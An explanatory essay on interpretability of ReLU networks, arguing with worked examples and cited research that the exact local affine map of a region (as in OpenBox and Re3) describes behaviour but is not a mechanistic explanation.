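# Why an exact local affine map of a ReLU network is not a mechanistic explanation

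## ReLU networks, their affine pieces, and what counts as a mechanistic explanation

A ReLU network is a neural network that uses only two operations, weighted sums and the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It divides its input space into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece it computes a single affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Anyone who has the weights can write that function down exactly, in closed form. Some researchers therefore offer it as an explanation of the network, and lately some have presented it as mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. But researchers in that branch usually want an explanation to show which intermediate quantities the network computes, how each one arises from earlier ones, and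 where in the network this happens.

### From gates to an affine map

The input to a network is a vector x, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image. Layers of hidden units process it in turn. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (its bias), and applies ReLU to the result, z. Training sets the weights and biases, and after training they stay the same for every input. With two hidden layers the whole computation is

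```
h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)
y  = W₃h₂ + b₃
```

where each row of W₁ holds the weights of one unit in the first hidden layer, b₁ holds that layer's biases, and so on. The output layer has no ReLU.

A hidden unit is on when its z is positive and off otherwise. This on/off state is the unit's gate, and the list of all gates for a given input is that input's activation pattern. ReLU multiplies z by 1 when the unit is on and by 0 when it is off. For a whole layer, that amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. So h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁) and h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂), and substituting each line into the next gives

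```
y = Ax + b
A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁
b = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃
```

Each additional hidden layer adds another factor of the form DW. The formula is exact, but D₁ and D₂ depend on x, so this A and b hold only for inputs with the same activation pattern as x. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known statement of the closed form, under the name OpenBox, in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that A is also the network's Jacobian at x, the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, which makes A easy to compute. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), a control-theoretic treatment of interpretability, obtains the same DW factors by linearising a network around an operating point.

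Take a network with two inputs, units p and q in the first hidden layer, and units r and s in the second:

```
p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
r = ReLU(2p + q − 1)
s = ReLU(p + q − 4)
y = 3r + 5s + 1
```

At the input (1, 2), the four values of z are −1, 2, 1 and −2, so q and r are on, p and s are off, and the output is 4. Multiplying out the matrices gives y = 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 5, which also equals 4 at (1, 2). Only the route through q and r is open from the inputs to the output. In general, each entry of A is the sum, over such open routes, of the product of the weights along each route. The weight of 5 on s does not contribute to A because s is off.

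When the two inputs are swapped to (2, 1), unit p turns on, the map becomes 9x₁ − 3x₂ − 5, and the output is 10. If the gates were frozen at their values for (1, 2), the predicted output would be 4.

### The shape and number of regions

A region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. It is always a convex polytope, a flat-sided and possibly unbounded set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A first-layer unit switches on the hyperplane where its z equals zero (a line, if there are two inputs), so fixing its gate restricts x to one side of that hyperplane. A second-layer unit's z is affine in x only once the first-layer gates are fixed, and fixing its gate then also restricts x to one side of a hyperplane. The same argument applies to each later layer, so every hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, and the set of points that satisfy a list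 of linear inequalities is convex. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves the result for any depth, with exactly as many inequalities as hidden units. In networks without biases, which *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) studies, the regions are cones and the maps have no constant term.

For (1, 2) in the example, the inequalities are x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ + x₂ > 2 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5. The second is redundant, and the other three describe half of a diagonal band. Where p is off and q is on, as here, r switches along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. Where both are on, it switches along 3x₁ − x₂ = 2. The two lines meet at (1, 1), which is on the line where p switches. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that, in general, deeper units switch along "bent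 hyperplanes", which can bend only where they meet the switching surface of a unit in an earlier layer.

Only ten of the sixteen possible patterns of the four units occur in the example; for instance, no input turns s on and leaves r off. Four of the ten have both r and s off, and there the output is 1 whatever the input, so four regions share one affine function. Hanin and Rolnick call such merged pieces linear regions and distinguish them from activation regions. Linear regions need not be convex, and much of the literature ignores the difference between the two. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes several more definitions that do not coincide. The distinction between linear and activation regions matters for explanation because the gates determine the affine map but cannot always be recovered from it.

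The maximum number of regions in a ReLU network grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average for random weights is much smaller. Per unit volume of input space, it is at most (T × number of units)ⁿ / n!, where n is the number of inputs, T is a constant, and the number of units is at least n. Depth does not appear in the formula. They also counted regions along two-dimensional slices of the input space while networks trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits. The count started near half the square of the number of units and changed little during training. For 60 units, that is about 1,800 regions in one slice. The exponent rises with the number of inputs, and an image has hundreds or thousands. Sattelberg and colleagues call it "wildly impractical" to enumerate all of a network's affine maps.

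### What makes an explanation mechanistic

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies at least four ways researchers use the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers work that discovers causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations. A broader sense covers any work that describes a network's internals. The word can also refer to the work of one particular research community, or to interpretability research as a whole. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) confirms that the field still lacks a shared formal definition.

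One could call an exact affine map mechanistic in the broad technical sense, since it is usually derived from the network's weights and gates. But this claim is weak, because within a region of an n-input network, the outputs at n + 1 affinely independent inputs determine A and b, so a person could recover the map without examining the weights or gates. The map therefore describes behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes behavioural descriptions, which summarise the relation between inputs and outputs, from mechanistic explanations, which try to identify the intermediate variables that produce that relation.

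The history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" supports the same conclusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that Chris Olah coined it around 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect an output. The simplest saliency map plots the gradient of one output, and in a ReLU network that gradient is a row of A.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a sharp opposition between mechanism and behaviour is misleading, because philosophical accounts of mechanistic explanation treat the two as interrelated. On that view, an exact affine map is still useful because it precisely describes some of the behaviour that a mechanism has to account for.

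Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explains the narrower idea by comparing a trained network to a compiled computer program. The parameters correspond to the program's binary code, and the activations, the outputs of the hidden units, correspond to its memory. A reverse engineer has to work out which parts of memory form a variable and what each variable represents. A reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. Likewise, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so interpreting the weight requires understanding both. Olah concludes that one must split the activations into parts that people can understand independently.

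Such parts go by the name of features: properties of the input that a network represents internally, as a unit or as a direction in activation space, and that later layers use. A set of features, together with the weights that connect them and jointly carry out part of a computation, is a circuit. Finding the right split is hard. Many units are "polysemantic", responding to several unrelated things, and Olah admits that a satisfying definition of a feature is surprisingly difficult to give. Some researchers accept any function of the input as a feature. Olah rejects this, because an arbitrary mixture of a car detector and a cat detector would then qualify. (So would Ax + b.)

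The comparison with programs also suggests a way around a practical problem. The volume of a network's input space grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so no one can understand the network by going through inputs one at a time. Researchers can study toy networks with few input dimensions, or study behaviour near one data point, which Olah identifies as roughly the approach of saliency maps. Programmers can instead read the code, a "non-exponential description" of what the program does on all its inputs. A region's affine map describes the network only within that region, so it is closest to the saliency map approach. It improves on an ordinary saliency map because the region has known borders and the map is exact inside them.

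Olah allows an exception for some special cases, such as attention-only transformers (simplified language models), where linearity makes it possible to describe all of a network's operations in terms of its inputs and outputs, without intermediate variables. Although a ReLU network is linear in the same sense inside a region, up to a constant, Ax + b covers its operations only once the gates are given, and the gates are themselves results of intermediate computation.

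Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, say that a mechanistic explanation needs a "what" (a simpler algorithm that tracks the network's internal computation) and a "where" (a mapping from the algorithm's variables to particular parts of the network). In their example, a vision model recognises rectangles using some modules that detect edges, others that detect right angles, and a final component that performs a logical AND to confirm that four right angles are present. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the activations that supposedly encode a right angle and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

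The same work's most awkward finding for this kind of explanation is that it need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), then searched exhaustively for explanations that passed the field's own tests. They found many incompatible ones, some using different algorithms and others placing the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An affine map is unique on a full-dimensional region, since only one A and one b fit the network's outputs there. But the map makes no testable claim about how the network computes those outputs.

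*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. The affine map Ax + b has perfect behavioural faithfulness on its region, but it has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's activations.

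The factored form W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ does have them, but with the gates filled in it is close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation, which is the full trace of the network's arithmetic on an input. Such a trace exists for every network and amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. They judge it usually neither concise nor illuminating. They also hold that the best explanation depends on what a person wants to do with it. For someone who only needs to know how small changes to one input change the output, A is a complete answer.

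### Four questions to put to any account

These sources differ in emphasis, but they support four tests that apply equally to an affine map and to a circuit.

1. Does the account identify the intermediate variables?
2. Does it explain why the gates take the values they do?
3. Does it predict the effect of internal interventions?
4. Does it cover many inputs more briefly than a list would?

The question about gates has two readings. The first is why these units are on or off for this input. In the example, p compares x₁ with x₂, and it is off at (1, 2) because x₂ is larger. For a unit deep inside an image classifier, the corresponding inequality always exists, but it involves hundreds or thousands of pixels and is about as hard to interpret as A. A useful answer identifies the property of the input that the inequality tests.

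It can also mean asking why training produced units with these weights and thresholds. A complete account of the trained network could leave that question open, and most do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* observes that mechanistic interpretability has generally prioritized describing learned mechanisms over explaining how and why they form. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies their formation by comparing ReLU networks during training with gated linear networks, whose gates are set externally, so that training changes only the weights. On one task with an adjustable parameter Δ, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units behaved like whichever of two gated networks learned faster. A straight boundary can solve the task whenever Δ is above zero, but the network switched to a nonlinear boundary once Δ fell below about √(2/3), or 0.82. The difference in learning speed explains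 those gates, and inspecting a single input would not reveal it.

In an intervention, we change an internal activation and record the output. If we set q to 0 at the input (1, 2), r and s both receive negative sums, and the output falls from 4 to 1. The formula 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 5 does not include q, so it cannot represent this change. The factored form includes q, but with frozen gates it gives −2, because it keeps r open when r has switched off.

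Predicting an output correctly is still a modest standard. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that information a researcher can decode from an activation may play no part in producing the behaviour, and that an intervention that changes the output shows that a component matters but not what it does. When researchers disable an attention head in a language model, for example, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's contribution with their response. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which operation a component performs, then deriving where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

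The demand for brevity comes from the idea that to understand something is to compress it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this view from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who holds that a person understands a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the data or predict new data. In the four-unit example, the affine description needs seven distinct functions, each with its own domain, while the alternative is five lines of definitions that hold everywhere. The difference is trivial at that size but enormous for an image classifier. Brevity is not sufficient, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the file it compresses. A network's weights also cover every input in a finite number of symbols, but Olah's hope for them depends on someone being able to find out what they mean.

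## Three small networks that share one affine map

Some networks are small enough to work through by hand, and they already show what an exact affine map can leave out. The three below take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and have one hidden layer and no biases:

```
Network A:  y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)
Network B:  y = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)
Network C:  y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)
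```

For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, so a pair of units computing ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) can carry z through the hidden layer unchanged. Network A carries x₂ through and adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero if x₁ is smaller, so its output is max(x₁, x₂). Network B computes the same maximum by carrying x₁ through and adding any excess of x₂ over x₁. Network C carries x₁ through and has no connection to x₂.

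### One map, three computations

At the input (3, 1), network A's comparison unit, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is 2, ReLU(x₂) is 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is off, so the output is 3. As long as these gates don't change, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, an affine map with row (1, 0) and constant zero. In network B, the comparison unit, ReLU(x₂ − x₁), is off, and only ReLU(x₁) is on. Networks B and C both give the same output and affine map as A.

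The map y = x₁ describes network C's behaviour on every input. For A and B, it holds only while x₁ is the larger input, and it leaves out the comparison between the inputs. "The output is the larger input" would be a better account of A and B.

The zero in the row (1, 0) has a different cause in each network. C does not use x₂. In B, the only unit that receives x₂ is off. In A, both active units receive x₂, but one carries it to the output with a weight of −1 and the other with +1, so the effects cancel. Changing x₂ on one route at a time shows each effect separately. If x₂ rises from 1 to 2 only where it enters the comparison unit, A's output falls from 3 to 2. If it rises only where it enters the carrying pair, the output rises to 4. If it rises in both places, the output stays at 3, and the map describes only this case.

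Silencing the comparison unit (setting it to zero) separates the networks further, as does swapping the inputs:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Map at (3, 1) | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| Output at (3, 1), comparison unit silenced | 1 | 3 | (no such unit) |
| Output at (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Map at (1, 3) | x₂ | x₂ | x₁ |
| Output at (1, 3), comparison unit silenced | 3 | 1 | (no such unit) |

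Removing the comparison unit makes A return x₂ and B return x₁ for every input, so anyone editing or pruning one of these networks would need to know whether it was A or B. Silencing units at (3, 1) does not distinguish B from C, because B's comparison unit is already off there. Distinguishing them requires switching that unit on or moving to an input where x₂ is larger than x₁.

### Why the map cannot tell them apart

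The argument applies beyond these examples. Write f for the function that a network computes and J for its Jacobian at an input x. (This matrix was A in the previous section, but A is now the name of a network.) Inside x's region, the affine map sends an input z to Jz + (f(x) − Jx). The values of f in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of x determine both J and the offset f(x) − Jx. If two networks compute the same function in that neighbourhood, they have the same map at x, however different their units are. The map therefore omits any internal differences between the two networks, such as which unit makes a comparison or what happens when it fails.

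Networks A and C give the same output near (3, 1) but differ elsewhere, so a second affine map, taken at (1, 3), distinguishes them. Networks A and B both output x₁ where x₁ is larger and x₂ where x₂ is larger, over the whole plane, so even a complete list of their affine functions and the regions where each applies would be identical for both.

Researchers who work on attribution treat this insensitivity as a requirement. An attribution method divides the credit for a prediction among the components of the input, such as pixels or words, usually by comparing the input with a neutral baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require such a method to give identical results for any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs, an axiom they call implementation invariance. They argue that credit is a relation between output and input, and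 that its definition does not refer to anything in between. Also, if an architecture can represent the same function with different weights, the weights that training reaches can depend on the random starting point. One of their applications is a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs. A doctor who wants to know which part of a photograph raised the grade would not want the answer to depend on that starting point.

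Gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule yields the same derivative whatever the intermediate quantities are. Integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, therefore satisfies it too. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each component by the change in the corresponding input. With (0, 0) as the baseline, all three networks receive the same attribution at (3, 1), namely 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, changes the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over all orders. It gives 2.5 and 0.5 for A and B, but 3 and 0 for C, because one of the orders passes through (0, 1), where A and B output 1 and C outputs 0. This method also satisfies the axiom, so it cannot distinguish A from B either.

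For a mechanistic explanation the same property is a defect. "Silencing the comparison unit at (3, 1) lowers the output to 1" is true of A and false of B. A method that must return the same result for both must either omit such statements or be wrong about one network. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without the axiom, attributions might carry information about aspects of the implementation such as architecture. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends the axiom for scores that measure how inputs interact, and criticises an earlier method for relying on a network's first layer, since two networks can compute the same function but "differ greatly in their first layer". Networks A and B do this, and a reverse engineer wants to find that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have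 not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

A method does not become mechanistic just by violating the axiom, though. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two further networks at (3, 1):

```
f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))
```

The networks f and g compute the same function, but f subtracts the 1 after the first ReLU and g subtracts it before. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both. DeepLIFT, which passes finite differences instead of gradients back through the layers, assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Its scores depend on the implementation, but a reader can't tell from the scores where the subtraction takes place.

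### Frozen gates and the choice of variables

One might hope to rescue the intermediate steps by keeping the map in factored form. Take only the units that are on, let the rows of W₁ hold their input weights, and let W₂ hold their output weights. The matrix of the map is W₂W₁. But for any invertible matrix M of the right size,

```
W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)
```

so MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ are an equally exact factorization, with different intermediate variables. In network A at (3, 1), the variables are x₁ − x₂ and x₂, and the output is their sum. Choose M so that it adds the second variable to the first:

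```
W₁ = [1 −1]    W₂ = [1  1]    M = [1  1]
     [0  1]                       [0  1]

MW₁ = [1  0]    W₂M⁻¹ = [1  0]
      [0  1]
```

Now the variables are x₁ and x₂, the output is x₁, and the comparison no longer appears. Both factorizations multiply out to (1, 0). With k active units, M has k² entries that one can vary almost freely, and the product gives no basis for preferring one choice over another.

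The gates do favour one basis, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. If we mix the units before the ReLU and unmix them afterwards, the result in general differs from applying ReLU alone. For example, if we install the new weights in network A and leave its third unit unchanged, the altered network still outputs 3 at (3, 1), but at (1, 3) it outputs 1, where A outputs 3. The only mixtures that preserve the output of every ReLU network are those that just reorder the units or multiply each by a positive number. (Doubling a unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weights changes nothing, since ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z).) The nonlinearity therefore makes x₁ − x₂ a variable of the computation and distinguishes it from the other combinations that would work equally well inside the region. This doesn't show that single units are always the best features, but an account that freezes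 the gates leaves out the main evidence on that question.

The amount of information lost about the weights grows quickly with network size. A network for MNIST digits with 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs has 784 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 10 = 268,800 weights. The matrix of one region's affine map has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries, about a thirty-fourth as many. With the gates held fixed, the weights can therefore move in at least 268,800 − 7,840 = 260,960 independent directions without changing that matrix, to first order. Rescaling the 512 hidden units accounts for only 512 of these directions, and the others alter what the intermediate layers compute.

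### What all the regions together reveal

A defender of affine maps can answer that this compares one region with a whole network, and that the maps of a network's many regions together contain far more information. This is a good reply, because for many ReLU networks the complete input–output function determines the weights, apart from the order and scale of the units.

The difference between neighbouring maps shows a unit that neither map shows on its own. When an input to network A crosses the line x₁ = x₂ towards larger x₁, the map changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The difference, (1, −1), is the comparison unit's pair of input weights multiplied by its output weight of 1. More generally, Finkel and colleagues describe how, in networks with one hidden layer and no biases, crossing a unit's boundary changes the map by a matrix of rank at most one (a column of output weights times a row of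 input weights), and this change is the same wherever the input crosses that boundary.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this idea into a procedure for deep networks that needs only the ability to query the output:

1. Search along lines through input space for points where the gradient jumps, and fit a hyperplane to the boundary around each point.
2. Test whether the boundary continues along the whole hyperplane. If it does, it belongs to a first-layer unit, and its equation gives that unit's weights and bias up to a scale factor and a sign.
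3. Follow each remaining boundary to where it bends at an earlier unit's boundary. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. This step also settles the signs left open in the layer before.

They prove that the procedure recovers the architecture and all hidden weights, up to reordering and rescaling, for almost every network in which the boundaries of any two connected units intersect and the affine function changes at every boundary. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers, including networks trained on MNIST, with very small errors. They also recovered second layers, although they sometimes missed a small fraction of those weights. Some omissions are unavoidable because, if a later unit is on only when an earlier one is off, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on any output.

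Later work strengthens the reply. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling of the hidden units. They also show that the maximum number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the MNIST network, including its 522 biases, this is 269,322 − 512 = 268,810, whereas a single region's affine map has 7,850 numbers, including its constants.

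How common such weights are depends on the architecture. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) considers networks with two hidden layers in which the first is no wider than the input. It bounds the probability that a network's function determines its parameters when they are drawn at random from a ball around zero. If each hidden layer has two units, this probability is between 37.5 and about 77 per cent. The MNIST network also has the required shape, and its probability differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁷⁴. Trained weights are not random draws, so this figure guarantees nothing about a particular trained network. Still, it would be wrong to claim that the functions of large ReLU networks generally leave their weights largely undetermined.

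### Where recovery fails

Networks A and B are an exception because they violate the condition that the function change at every boundary. No procedure based on queries could distinguish them. In A, the gates of ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) both switch along the line x₂ = 0, but the map is the same on both sides. The map changes only at x₁ = x₂. When x₁ becomes the larger input, A's comparison unit switches on and adds (1, −1) to the map, while B's switches off and removes (−1, 1), which is the same change. The change shows that some unit compares the inputs, but not on which side of the boundary that unit is active.

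A and B are arguably contrived, because each has two hidden units that switch along the same hyperplane, and randomly chosen weights would practically never produce such a pair. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, the function computed by a one-hidden-layer network without such a pair determines its weights up to the order and scale of the hidden units.

But the objection has less force when the inputs cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness or the output of an earlier ReLU layer. There, a unit with positive weights is always on and carries its weighted sum through alone. For non-negative inputs,

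```
ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂)  =  ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(1.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)
```

No two units here switch along the same line, and the networks remain equal under small changes to the weights on the left if the weights on the right change to match. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show when such reversals are possible inside a network. If a layer has fewer always-on units than inputs, and fewer than outputs, the function determines the direction of every unit that switches. If it has as many always-on units as inputs, and at least as many outputs, the always-on units can compensate for any combination of reversals. Because their gates never switch, those gates don't distinguish one always-on unit from another. The function determines only the product of these units' input and output weights, so a matrix M can again be inserted, as long as the units stay on.

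Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, translate networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Two networks compute the same function on a box of inputs exactly when applying the axioms of this logic, extended to allow real-valued weights, turns one formula into the other in finitely many steps. This result covers only non-degenerate networks, with inputs and outputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On the unit square, one of the axioms amounts to exchanging A for B: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in their number of layers. In Zhang and Bölcskei's example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one.

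The exceptions can also occur in networks with no superfluous units. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though removing any unit would change it. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sums up the field by describing the identifiability of ReLU networks as geometric and dependent on architecture. Networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU are simpler, since their function determines the weights up to the order of the units and some sign changes.

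### From recovered weights to an explanation

Many ReLU networks have weights that are determined by the function they compute. In such a network, the information that identifies the weights lies in the boundaries between regions: where they run, how they bend and how the map changes across them. An explanation that consists of the map at one input contains none of this. Adding the neighbouring regions helps only a little when the network has many more units than inputs. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that in a d-dimensional input space a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however large the network. Each shared face belongs to one unit, so with ten inputs and a thousand hidden units, an average region touches the boundaries of at most twenty units. Listing every region is impractical, so Rolnick and Körding sample points on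 the boundaries instead.

Their procedure recovers a set of weight matrices, which is remarkable for an outsider who can only send queries to a network. An interpretability researcher usually has the weights from the start and needs them to write the affine map in closed form. In Olah's comparison of a network to a compiled program, recovering the weights is like recovering the binary code. Someone who has recovered the three hidden units of network A still has to notice that subtracting x₂, cutting the result off at zero and adding x₂ back gives the larger of two numbers. That takes a line of algebra with three units, but with 512 units and 784 inputs the researcher first has to find out which quantities the units compare.

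## OpenBox and its successors: exact region maps offered as interpretation

When Chu and colleagues introduced OpenBox, they criticised other ways of explaining neural networks. A simpler model trained to imitate a network may disagree with it. Labelling hidden units one by one gives an impression of the parts but does not explain a particular decision. Methods that probe a network around one input only approximate it, and they can give very different explanations for two images that look identical and receive the same prediction. OpenBox instead explains a ReLU network by its affine maps. This is attractive because the network is equivalent to a linear classifier inside a region, and statisticians have been interpreting linear classifiers for decades. Someone who has to defend a loan refusal or a medical prediction could then point to coefficients that reproduce the network's score exactly.

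### How OpenBox works

Chu and colleagues define an interpretation as the "decision features" that determine a network's decision boundary, and they ask for two properties. Exactness means that the interpretable model is mathematically equivalent to the network. Consistency means that similar inputs receive similar interpretations. The algorithm is short:

1. Run a training example through the network and record its activation pattern.
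2. If the pattern is new, compute the region's affine map and the inequalities that bound the region, and store both.
3. Repeat for the rest of the training set. Add an entry later whenever a new input arrives with an unseen pattern.

This avoids listing all the regions a network could have. For a fixed network, the computation grows at most in proportion to the number of training examples times the number of input dimensions.

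In a classifier, the matrix of the affine map has one row per class and one column per pixel. The row for a class holds that class's decision features, which are weights on pixels, unlike the internal features that Olah wants to find. A positive weight means that brightening the pixel raises the score for the class. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same pattern to every row would therefore change all the decision features without changing any probability. With two classes, the weights affect the probabilities only through the difference between the two rows.

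OpenBox also tries to explain why an input lies in its region. Inside the region, each hidden unit's pre-activation z is an affine function of the input, and the sign of z gives one of the linear inequalities that define the region. Chu and colleagues call the affine function's coefficients the unit's "polytope boundary features". They discard inequalities that the others already imply and interpret the features of those that remain.

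### Boots, bags, coats and pullovers

The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing. One task was to tell ankle boots from bags, and the other to tell coats from pullovers. Each task had 8,000 training images and 6,000 test images. The networks had two hidden layers, of eight and two units, so at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 activation patterns were possible. Chu and colleagues also trained a second version of each network with weights constrained to be non-negative and sparse.

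| | Boots and bags | Coats and pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns found, ordinary network | 78 | 23 |
| Patterns found, constrained network | 3 | 18 |
| Test accuracy, logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.839 |
| Test accuracy, ordinary network | 0.999 | 0.868 |
| Test accuracy, constrained network | 0.999 | 0.867 |

OpenBox matched the network's predictions on every sampled test image. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of an input, often failed to match them and sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. To measure consistency, Chu and colleagues compared each image's decision features with those of its nearest neighbour and found them identical for about half of the images. OpenBox guarantees the same interpretation only for images in the same region, and it does not ensure that similar images on opposite sides of a boundary get similar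 interpretations.

For boots and bags, the decision features were easy to read, highlighting the ankle and heel of a boot and the upper left corner of a bag. On the harder task, logistic regression picked out recognisable parts such as the collar of a coat, but the ordinary network's features were less clear. Chu and colleagues say that the network's better accuracy "comes at the cost of cluttered decision features that may be hard to understand". This matters because the cluttered map is just as exact as a clean one.

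Their remedy was the constrained training, which lowered test accuracy by only 0.001. The decision features then showed the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. But the training produces a different network that is easier to read, so it doesn't help someone who needs to understand a network already in use.

The constrained networks also used their gates very little. The one for coats and pullovers put 7,874 of its 8,000 training images into a single region, where it classified 89.4 per cent correctly. Chu and colleagues compare this to "divide and conquer", in which the network sets a few awkward images aside so that a linear classifier can separate the others. But the 126 images set aside are too few to explain the improvement over ordinary logistic regression, which reached 84.7 per cent on the training set. If the large region's map were applied to all 8,000 images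 and failed on all 126, it would still be right on about 88 per cent. Logistic regression can represent the same decision boundary, so most of the gain came from a better linear function and not from switching between several. One affine map almost completely describes how that network behaves, but the network is unusually simple.

Chu and colleagues tested the usefulness of the interpretations in two ways, both on the constrained networks. In the "hacking" test, setting the pixels with the largest decision features to zero changed the predicted probabilities more, and flipped more labels, than removing the same number of pixels chosen by LIME. In the debugging test, they examined images that the network had misclassified with high confidence. A coat with a scattered mosaic pattern overlapped more with the pullover features than with the coat features, and the network classified it as a pullover.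 A pullover with a white collar and breast overlapped more with the coat features and was classified as a coat. These results are useful for finding which pixels pushed an image towards a class. But both tests change or inspect the input, so neither provides evidence about what the hidden units compute.

### Re3 and the word "mechanistic"

Chu and colleagues did not call OpenBox mechanistic interpretability, but later work has made stronger claims for the same mathematics. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) describes a region-by-region representation as "a possible path to the interpretability of neural networks", and also uses it as a step towards translating networks into logic. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) go further and use the term in their title, *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*.

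Barua and colleagues' method, ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), computes the same A and b as OpenBox for a single input. OpenBox visits only regions that contain data, although Barua and colleagues criticise it for analysing every linear region, and Re3 amounts to one pass through OpenBox's loop. Re3's additions are mainly practical: software for developers, each feature's exact contribution to the class scores and probabilities, rankings of feature importance averaged over a dataset, and counts of active and inactive units. The study uses small fully connected networks, with one hidden layer of 8 units, two of 8 and 4, or three of 16, 8 and 4, as well as convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

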